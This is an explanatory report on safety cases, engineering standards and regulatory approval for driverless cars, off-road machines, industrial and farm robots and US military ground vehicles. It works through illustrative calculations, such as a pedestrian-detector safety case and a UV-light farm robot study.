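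Developers can also restrict where and when the vehicle drives. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes an interim remedy that uses maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. Earlier miles on dry roads remain relevant to this narrower operating domain, but Waymo will need evidence from flooded roads before it removes the restriction.

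## Safety cases, standards and approval for driverless road vehicles

An authority has to decide whether to approve a driverless car before anyone knows how the car will perform over hundreds of millions of miles. The rules that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 make this decision depend on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in its operating domain. Britain had already made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

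A *claim* in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops in time for pedestrians". *Evidence* is a test result, a proof or an operating record. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under which assumptions. Engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with evidence.

### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

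Suppose a driverless car uses a learned detector to find pedestrians in camera images. Its operating domain is paved city streets in daylight, at no more than 10 m/s. The main claim is that the car is acceptably unlikely to injure someone because the detector missed them. A short safety case, with invented figures, could divide this into five claims:

1. Detecting a pedestrian 20 m away is early enough. At 10 m/s the car covers 5 m during a half-second delay and 12.5 m while braking at 4 m/s², which leaves 2.5 m to spare. The evidence is a set of brake tests on dry and wet asphalt and a log of response times.
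2. The training and test images represent the operating domain. The evidence is a count of images by weather, clothing, height and posture, with an analysis of what is missing.
3. The detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at 20 m. The evidence is 3,000 independent test approaches without a miss, which gives 95% confidence.
4. A separate lidar check catches most of the pedestrians the detector misses. The evidence is a test in which the check missed 1 pedestrian in 100.
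5. The company will notice if any of these claims stops being true. The evidence is a procedure for reviewing near misses, and a named person with the power to halt the fleet.

The first claim also needs an assumption about how people move, because a pedestrian may step out from behind a van much less than 20 m away. IEEE 2846 requires developers to state such assumptions.

The weakest point is the link between the third and fourth claims. If the detector and the lidar check fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. If heavy rain makes both fail together, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles. It then misses someone once every 100 million miles at the lower rate and once every million miles at the higher one. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with serious injuries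 per million miles. If every miss seriously injured someone, the car would be about 20 times better than the benchmark at the lower rate and about 5 times worse at the higher one. The safety case has no evidence that the failures are independent, so the engineer should test both systems on the same approaches, especially in rain.

The University of York's free AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out how to build the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, each with an argument template:

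1. Define the component's role and the system-level hazard it affects.
2. Turn the hazard into measurable requirements, such as "detect at 20 m".
3. Collect data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and justify that description.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate the model into the vehicle and check that the requirements still hold there.

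If the developers look at the verification failures in the fifth stage, retrain and test again on the same images, the results no longer show how the detector handles new cases. An omission in the second stage is harder to find. If the requirement mentions only people who are standing or walking, a detector that misses wheelchair users can pass every later stage.

### What the standards cover

Several standards specify what a safety case, or the work supporting it, should contain. They differ mainly in the kind of failure they address.

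| Document | Edition | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Requirements; private assessors issue certificates |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards when nothing has malfunctioned | Requirements; private assessors issue certificates |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Learned components and other AI in road vehicles | Provisional requirements and guidance; some assessors issue certificates |
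| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | The automated driving system as a whole | Mainly guidance |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Whether the safety case is complete | Requirements; independent assessors check conformity |
| AMLAS | First, 2021 | The argument for a learned component | Guidance |

ISO publishes standards but doesn't certify anything. A certificate from a private assessor can serve as evidence in a safety case, but it doesn't permit a car to drive on public roads.

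ISO 26262 deals with faults such as a broken wire, a memory error or a software bug. For each dangerous malfunction, engineers rate the severity of the harm from 0 to 3, the exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters) from 0 to 4, and the controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm) from 0 to 3. The ratings determine an *Automotive Safety Integrity Level*, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the development must be. If no rating is zero, the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management.

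Removing the driver can raise the ASIL a fault requires. Suppose a fault makes the steering pull gently in traffic, with a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. A driver can easily correct the pull, so controllability is 1, the total is 8 and the fault requires ASIL B. In a car without a driver, controllability is 3, the total is 10 and the same fault requires ASIL D.

For ASIL D, the standard's target is less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. Driving Waymo's 271.3 million miles at an average of 25 mph would take about 11 million hours. A system failing at exactly the target limit would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in that time.

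No such figure exists for a neural network that fails to detect a pedestrian while every chip works correctly. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard under the term "intended functionality". Engineers look for a weakness in the design, such as a detector trained on few images of umbrellas, and for a condition that triggers it, such as a rainy afternoon. They then reduce the risk from known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The Cruise dragging is an example of this kind of hazard, since investigators found no malfunction that contributed to it.

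ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI components. It covers component requirements, data set management, training, testing, in-service monitoring and the safety argument that combines them. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must review within three years and can keep for at most six. ISO/TS 5083 covers the complete driving system, from the choice of operating domain to validation and operation on the road.

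UL 4600, an American standard, applies to the safety case itself. It contains long lists of common mistakes and of topics that the argument must address, but it sets no pass mark for driving. In the pedestrian example, an assessor using these lists would look for the missing evidence of independence. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a congressional hearing that conforming to the industry's own standards is "the only viable way to get safety". Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he has a stake in the matter, but the Cruise case supports at least the weaker point that checking only for malfunctions is not enough.

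### Where proofs and statistical bounds fit

A proof can establish one step of the argument. For the pedestrian detector, an engineer can prove that the car stops before reaching a stationary pedestrian if it detects them at least 17.5 m away, brakes at 4 m/s² or more and responds within half a second. The calculation then needs no further testing, but the three conditions become claims that need their own evidence, from detection tests, brake tests and timing logs. A proof about a neural barrier function would also depend on such claims, about the dynamics model, the disturbance limit and the accuracy of the state estimate.

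Conformal calibration can support the claim about missed pedestrians. The engineer could use held-out images to set the detector's threshold so that the chance of missing a new pedestrian is at most 1%. Because the main claim concerns injuries per mile, the engineer must also establish how often the car meets pedestrians, how often the lidar check fails when the detector does, and whether failures are correlated across repeated observations of the same person. The 1% bound requires new pedestrians to resemble the held-out ones. Before deployment, the evidence for this is the evidence behind the claim about representative data; afterwards, it comes from monitoring.

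An average bound can also hide a group at much higher risk, as it did with one of Mootz and colleagues' filters. A safety case should therefore give separate results for children, wheelchair users and other groups the detector might miss more often.

Safety filters can also lower the integrity level required of a learned network. ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a requirement between sufficiently independent components. They could assign the full ASIL D requirement for emergency braking to a simple lidar layer, like the one in Perception Simplex, and develop the network under ordinary quality management. This reduces what they must show about the network, but only for obstacles that the lidar layer can detect.

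### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two nearly identical sets of rules for systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated operating domain. The rules cover cars that hand control back to a driver in some situations, but not driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The version for type approval covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, but not farm tractors, according to the category list on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

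Manufacturers must operate a safety management system, a set of processes for finding and controlling hazards from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check these processes. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which a government authority or a designated assessor reviews. The supporting tests must combine simulation, closed tracks and public roads. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that manufacturers must understand the limits of their simulation tools and show that the tools are credible, and that authorities may demand demonstrations or more tests.

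The rules contain few numerical pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The performance requirements are broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, quotes several from the January draft, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". The system must also obey traffic rules and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

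The draft includes "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. A similar rule would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the pedestrian. The Alliance objects that such an agent may take a long time to arrive in some places. This is a fair point, but the risk of waiting depends on where the car has stopped, and a manufacturer can address that risk in the safety case.

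Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's tests and can choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operating domain for "confirmatory" tests. A proposal for the same guidance would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any crash during testing and, if its system played a part, show before approval that it had dealt with the cause.

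Vehicles must record safety-relevant data, and manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report serious events. Under the draft, an injury that needs "medical attention" would trigger a report, but the Alliance warns that this might include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so regulators are studying near misses. A European Commission paper from October, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), tested simple danger measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. The measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead had an "area under the curve" of 0.883, which means that if a crash and a stretch of normal driving are picked at random, the crash will have the higher danger score about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for screening a large fleet's data, but most alarms could still be false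 because normal driving is vastly more common than crashes.

Several gaps remain. A British paper from September lists requirements in the UN Regulation that have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Another British paper raises the possibility of new requirements for what a vehicle does when the remote help it expects doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a decision or find its cause. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage data, training and changes to their AI, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. Such an audit would have to examine updates closely, since a Waymo release caused the school bus violations.

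### When the UN rules take effect

Reports of the June vote gave different dates for the rules' entry into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said it was expected "in roughly one month", while a UN official in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The two versions of the rules belong to different treaties, and neither took effect for vehicles within a month.

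The type-approval version is UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom. The United Nations (2026) sent the parties a treaty notice on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, which would take 13 of the 62, the Regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027. That many objections are unlikely, since the parties that took part in the June vote were unanimous. The "one month" may have referred to the notice, which came about five weeks after the vote.

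Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. A committee established the regulation in June, but it sets no date for vehicles to comply. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is then expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its own law. A party that decides it can't do so tells the UN why.

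The difference matters most for trade. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with an approval from one country can sell the vehicle in the other countries that apply the Regulation, without another approval. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. Countries that recognise one another's approvals also depend on one another's judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that accept another country's approval, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Without numerical pass marks, a manufacturer could look for the authority that is easiest to convince.

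The EU already has its own type-approval law for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). According to Inside Global Tech, the EU will probably add the UN Regulation to its system soon.

### China and the United States

China and the United States both voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but they are using it differently. China released a mandatory national standard for automated driving in August 2026. In January, its representative had told the UN working party that the national rule builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions to fit China's regulatory system. A manufacturer can therefore probably reuse much of its European safety case in China, but it must also meet the added Chinese provisions, and a European approval doesn't count there.

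The United States has no federal approval step for driverless cars. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if a defect appears later. Many of those standards assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) reports on a project that examined how 81 of them apply to unconventional vehicles, including those with automated driving systems. Meeting the standards shows little about how well the software drives, since a car with compliant brakes and mirrors can still illegally pass a stopped school bus.

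US law also makes it hard to copy the UN text. Federal safety standards must be objective, so that a manufacturer can determine whether its vehicle complies. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not adopt the text as regulation. The Alliance makes a related argument about traffic rules, which states and cities write and which often call for judgement. The Alliance still supported the UN vote, and wants any US version to keep self-certification.

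Federal policy for now consists of proposals and voluntary guidance. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules with a clearer federal framework. On 31 July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. In an October presentation to the UN group, it listed safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and behaviour after a crash among the possible chapters. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so a final version is unlikely before the second half of that year.

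US states decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads. California requires permits from its motor vehicle department, and a robotaxi company also needs permission from the utilities commission to carry passengers. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. Texas applicants largely vouch for their own vehicles, for example by stating that the vehicles can obey traffic laws and stop safely if the system fails. State officials can act faster than a federal rulemaking, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permit. But when a permit relies on a company's statements, the state has little independent evidence about the software.

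### Can an authority trust a safety case?

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe and may stop looking when they have enough to fill the document. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that those who prepared it had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was "safe anyway".

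Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. A safety case can include this work by having a separate team write down what would make each claim false and look for evidence of it. In the pedestrian example, the team would look for weather that makes both the camera and the lidar fail. UL 4600's lists of common mistakes and the UN's confirmatory tests also help, but an assessor who sees only the evidence the manufacturer selected can still miss the same problems as the manufacturer.

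The other weakness is the standard of proof. The UN rules require the absence of "unreasonable risk" but set no numerical limit. Under one proposal for the guidance, a performance problem creates an unreasonable risk only when analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it does, which is circular. Another proposal, on tests of how the system falls back to a safe state, deleted references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. One authority could therefore accept 30 successful fallbacks, which are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%, while another demands 3,000.

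The comparison with a "competent and careful" driver looks more definite, and an earlier UN rule made it measurable for a few situations, so the Alliance goes too far in saying that nobody can currently measure it. Guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then needs 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 m/s². At 10 m/s, that driver stops in 21 m. The car with the pedestrian detector brakes less hard but needs only 17.5 m because it reacts sooner. If the model driver needed only 0.7 seconds in total before braking, however, the driver would stop in 16.5 m and the car would fail the comparison. The verdict therefore depends on the numbers regulators choose. The model also covers only motorway situations, such as another car cutting in, and doesn't address how to judge whether a child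 is about to run into the road.

Fixed pass-or-fail tests avoid these arguments, and two authorities running the same test should reach the same result. But a manufacturer can pass them without making a safe product. In 2015, US regulators revealed that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A learned driving system can also do better in the test than on the road, without any intent to cheat, because developers who know the test scenarios will train on them. Even without such training, passing shows little about rare failures. A car that succeeds in 20 randomly chosen scenarios could still fail in up to 14% of the scenarios they were drawn from, at 95% confidence.

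Authorities can combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case and then running tests that the manufacturer hasn't seen. If an assessor draws 50 new scenarios at random, a car that fails in 5% of such scenarios has a 92% chance of failing at least once, while a car that fails in 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance. Such tests are therefore useful for exposing an exaggerated safety case, but for rare failures the authority still depends on the quality of the argument and on what the manufacturer reports after the cars are on the road.

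## Standards for off-road machines, mobile robots and military vehicles

The UN rules for driverless road vehicles don't apply to machines that work in quarries, fields or warehouses. The standard for such a machine depends on what it does, where it works and who may come near it. The utility vehicle from the ditch example would come under one standard in a quarry, another on a farm and a third in the US Army.

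### Which standard covers which machine

Most of these standards come from ISO. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

| Standard | Machines | Edition | People and stopping | Learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 17757 | Earth-moving and mining machines | Second, 2019 | Controlled access to the work zone, remote stops | No dedicated clause |
| ISO 18497 | Farm machines and tractors | Four parts, 2024 | Design principles for obstacle protection | No dedicated part |
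| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Second, 2023 | Person detection, clearances, speed limits by zone | No specific method |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Two parts, 2025 | Protective stops, monitored distance, force limits | No specific method |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots; a revision extends it to service robots | First, 2014 | Protective stops, speed and force limits | General clause on wrong autonomous decisions |
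| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

Mines protect people mainly by keeping them away from the machines. ISO confirmed the current edition of ISO 17757 (ISO, 2019) in 2024. The first edition (ISO, 2017) limits autonomous driving to a designated zone and requires a way to stop every machine from a safe distance. After a remote stop, the machine may move again only when an operator intervenes. Suppliers should state the longest delay before the brakes engage. If that delay were one second, the utility vehicle would need 22.5 m instead of 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s on gravel.

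The first edition also lists four perception failures: missing an object or detecting it late, detecting an object that isn't there, getting an object's position wrong, and misclassifying an object. Learned detectors typically make these errors, but the standard has no clause on how to train or test them.

ISO 3691-4 requires driverless trucks in warehouses to detect anyone in their path. Its tests use two cylinders, one 200 mm in diameter lying on the floor and one 70 mm in diameter standing upright. These tests suit a laser scanner, which responds to anything large enough, better than a neural network, which may ignore a cylinder if it was trained to recognise people, or miss a kneeling person if it was trained on cylinders.

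However, laser scanners have a short range. Suppose the utility vehicle carries one that reliably detects people within 4 m, and half a second passes before the brakes act. To stop before hitting someone, it can drive no faster than 4 m/s on gravel or 3.1 m/s on wet grass. Manufacturers who want more speed must either keep people out of the area, as mines do, or detect them from further away, which often means using cameras and learned software.

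Keeping people out of the work area is harder on a farm. ISO 18497-2 (ISO, 2024) sets principles for designing obstacle protection on farm machines, and another part of the series covers verification and validation. The four parts of ISO 18497 replace a single 2018 standard.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, excludes uses where the public has access (ISO, 2025). It allows a robot to work near people if the robot monitors its distance from them and stops in time. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s and the robot needs half a second to react and stop, the person covers 0.8 m in that time. The separation distance must also include the robot's own movement and any sensor error.

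None of these standards fully covers a humanoid robot in a factory. ISO explains in its proposal for ISO 25785-1 that ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO is still reviewing the new standard as a committee draft.

Stopping is the main difficulty for these robots, because cutting the power can make them fall. A falling robot 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 m. If it falls like a stiff, uniform rod, its head reaches the floor at about 7 m/s. So either the emergency stop has to lower the robot in a controlled way, or people have to stay out of its reach.

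### Why a performance level is not a detection rate

ISO 13849 defines *performance levels* from a to e, which machine standards often use to express the reliability of a safety function. Level d, which ISO 3691-4 requires for person detection, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act, as when a short circuit keeps the brakes from engaging. At the upper limit, a machine that runs continuously has one such failure every 114 years on average.

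Suppose the machine's detector misses one person in 1,000, and the machine meets one person an hour. The detector then misses 10⁻³ people per hour, or one every six weeks of continuous running. That rate is 1,000 times the upper limit for level d.

Engineers calculate the hourly failure rate from how often components break, whether there is a second channel and how many faults the self-tests catch. The calculation assumes that the function works when nothing is broken. The miss rate, by contrast, counts failures that happen while every component is working, and it depends on lighting, clothing and dust. Upgrading the electronics from level d to level e would prevent some breakdowns, but the detector would still miss one person every 1,000 hours.

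A low miss rate can't replace a performance level either, because a detector that recognises everyone is useless once its cable breaks. Converting one figure into the other also doesn't help. In a fenced mine where someone walks in front of the machine once a year, the same detector misses about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ people per hour, which falls within the range for level d. But the detector hasn't improved, and it still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the next person.

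If a machine encountered one person an hour and an engineer wanted fewer than 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, the detector could miss at most one person in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three million independent encounters without a miss.

### AI inside and outside the safety function

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) distinguishes three uses of AI around safety functions. A learned model can be part of the safety function, such as a network that decides when to brake for a pedestrian. A conventional safety function can protect equipment that AI controls, which is how Perception Simplex works. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function, for example by training a barrier function that they then verify.

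The second arrangement is the easiest to certify because existing standards cover its conventional part. However, it protects people only from hazards that this part can detect.

TR 5469 contains only guidance, but its successor, the TS 22440 series, will add requirements. DIN, the German standards body, says Part 1 covers the same three uses as TR 5469 and works alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, its British counterpart, says the series includes specific details on machine learning. ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains worked examples, on 11 April 2026. Until the series is published, a manufacturer that puts a neural network inside a safety function has to build much of the safety argument itself.

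### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to most machines sold in the EU, including driverless forklifts and many field robots. It excludes machines designed for military or police use, and road vehicles and farm tractors that have their own approval laws. It still covers equipment mounted on a tractor.

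Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". One covers separate safety components, and the other covers machines with such systems built in, for which the third party must assess only the built-in system.

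The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers only models that keep learning after sale or also those that learn during development and then stay fixed, a question raised on the compliance website Cristal Standards (2025). Most deployed models are fixed. The regulation requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which suggests the narrower reading. But a fixed network can be just as opaque, and it can equally fail to detect a person. A manufacturer with a fixed person detector would be prudent to plan for third-party assessment until the authorities settle the question.

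The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act would both have applied to a machine with a high-risk AI safety component. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk requirements directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet, so manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act in the meantime. The general safety requirements for machines apply throughout.

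Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, call the result a two-year limbo. In their example, a forklift with AI-supported braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

Their example is realistic, but the delay has another cause. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, reports that the AI Act's rules for AI in products now also start on 2 August 2028. Moving machinery out of the Act therefore adds no delay if the Commission meets its deadline. The more serious risk is that the new requirements will be late or weaker than the ones they replace.

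The AI requirements might also cover fewer machines than people expect, because they apply to high-risk AI. Under the European Union's definition, a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" could therefore affect both who checks a detector and which AI requirements it must meet.

### Military ground vehicles in the United States

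The US military assesses the safety of its own vehicles, mainly with MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 standard that covers everything from trucks to missiles. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and its probability over the life of a vehicle, then reduce the risk as far as they can. An official must accept the risk that remains, and higher risks require a more senior official.

A rate that looks acceptable per hour can look unacceptable over a vehicle's life. If the utility vehicle carries soldiers and driving into the ditch could kill them, the severity is "catastrophic". If the vehicle enters a ditch at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for level d, the probability over a 5,000-hour operating life is 0.005. That probability is "occasional" on the standard's example scale, and combined with catastrophic severity it is a high risk.

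Software gets a separate rating because engineers can't easily estimate how often it will fail. The rating combines the severity of the possible harm with how much control the software has. A controller gets the strictest rating if it steers the vehicle, nobody has time to intervene, and the harm could be fatal. Engineers must then analyse the requirements, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. An independent safety filter with time to intervene reduces the controller's degree of control, but potentially fatal hazards still get the strictest rating.

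Reading a neural network's code reveals little, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. If the team can't complete the required analysis, the standard treats the gap as a high risk, which a senior official may still accept. An army can therefore field a vehicle it needs urgently, but the official's acceptance doesn't prove that the vehicle has a low accident rate.

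The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapon systems and requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Any change to the system after operational testing requires new checks that its critical safety features still work. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a driverless supply truck falls under MIL-STD-882E instead. For armed vehicles, the directive mainly addresses the risk of engaging the wrong target, while the ordinary safety process covers hazards such as driving into a ditch.

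The Army Test and Evaluation Command runs many of the vehicle trials. It issues a safety release before soldiers take part in a test and a safety confirmation before the Army fields the equipment. Above the services, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of major programmes and reports to Congress. In May 2025, the defense secretary ordered that office's staff cut by about half.

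The standard, the directive and the office's unclassified annual reports are public, so outsiders can check what the process requires. They can rarely check how well a particular vehicle did, because hazard analyses, detailed test results and risk acceptances usually aren't published. Even for DARPA's RACER research vehicles, the public account of the first experiment gives the number of runs and the top speed, which isn't enough to calculate an intervention rate.

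### A farm robot, from hazard analysis to run-time checks

Civilian researchers have published more detail about their methods. In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) study a robot that uses ultraviolet light to control mildew on strawberry plants. The light can injure people's eyes, so the robot detects people with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object detection network.

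In *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025) began with a structured search for ways each task could go wrong. The most serious hazard was that the robot would fail to notice a person while moving from one row to the next. They calculated the risk with a model of the robot, the detector and a person who might approach, and counted an injury whenever the person came within 3 m during the move.

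Without a working detector, the probability of injury in the model was above 0.1. An average detector, which recognised people 70% of the time at 3 to 7 m and 40% of the time further away, reduced the risk by a factor of about 10. One that recognised them 99% of the time reduced it by a factor of about 100. The researchers label these results safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. In IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, SILs are the counterpart of performance levels.

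These labels mix up the two kinds of figure. IEC 61508 links SILs to factors of 10 and 100 only for functions that have to act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often, it limits dangerous failures per hour. It also sets requirements for hardware and software development that a detection rate can't satisfy. The model also gives the detector a fresh chance to notice the person at every time step, but a real detector may keep missing someone who is partly hidden by leaves.

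From the hazard analysis, the team derived five requirements, which amount to this table:

| Distance | Trained person detected | Untrained person detected |
|---|---|---|
| Over 7 m | Sound an alarm | Sound an alarm and slow down |
| 3 to 7 m | Sound an alarm and slow down | Turn off the light and stop |
| Under 3 m | Turn off the light and stop | Turn off the light and stop |

They then built a formal model of the safety controller, the software that carries out these responses. A model checker explored every sequence of events the model allows. It confirmed within seconds that the right response always follows within two time units of a detection and that the controller never gets stuck.

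The proof assumes that detections arrive at least one time unit apart, so it doesn't cover two people who appear almost at once. How close a person can get before the lamp goes out also depends on the length of a time unit on the real robot. If it is one second, a person walking towards the lamp at 1.5 m/s covers 3 m before the two-second deadline. Someone first detected 5 m away could therefore be 2 m from the lamp when it goes out, and the controller would still meet its requirement.

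The proof applies to a model, and the code on the robot may differ from that model. The team therefore wrote requirements in structured English and used software to turn them into monitors that run on the robot. If a monitor detects a violation, it can stop the robot or sound an alarm. Monitors can catch a programming error or a late response. However, a monitor that checks how the robot responds to detections can't catch the failure when the detector misses someone.

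Misclassification causes a similar problem. If the network labels an untrained visitor 5 m away as trained, the robot sounds an alarm and slows down but leaves the light on. This would count as correct under both the proof and the monitor. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes another formally verified safety layer for robots and also leaves open whether the sensor data entering it are valid.

The main evidence about perception is a classification accuracy of 94% in indoor laboratory tests, above the team's threshold of 70%. Accuracy doesn't show how many people the detector misses. If 100 of 1,000 test images contain a person, a network that misses 60 of those people and makes no other mistakes is 94% accurate but detects only 40% of them.

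The team also tested the robot outdoors and in a polytunnel, but did not report a miss rate for those trials. The treatment takes place at night, when people may be harder to detect than in a laboratory. To support the 99% detection rate in the better version of the risk model, the team would need about 300 independent night-time approaches without a miss, including people who are crouching or partly hidden by plants.
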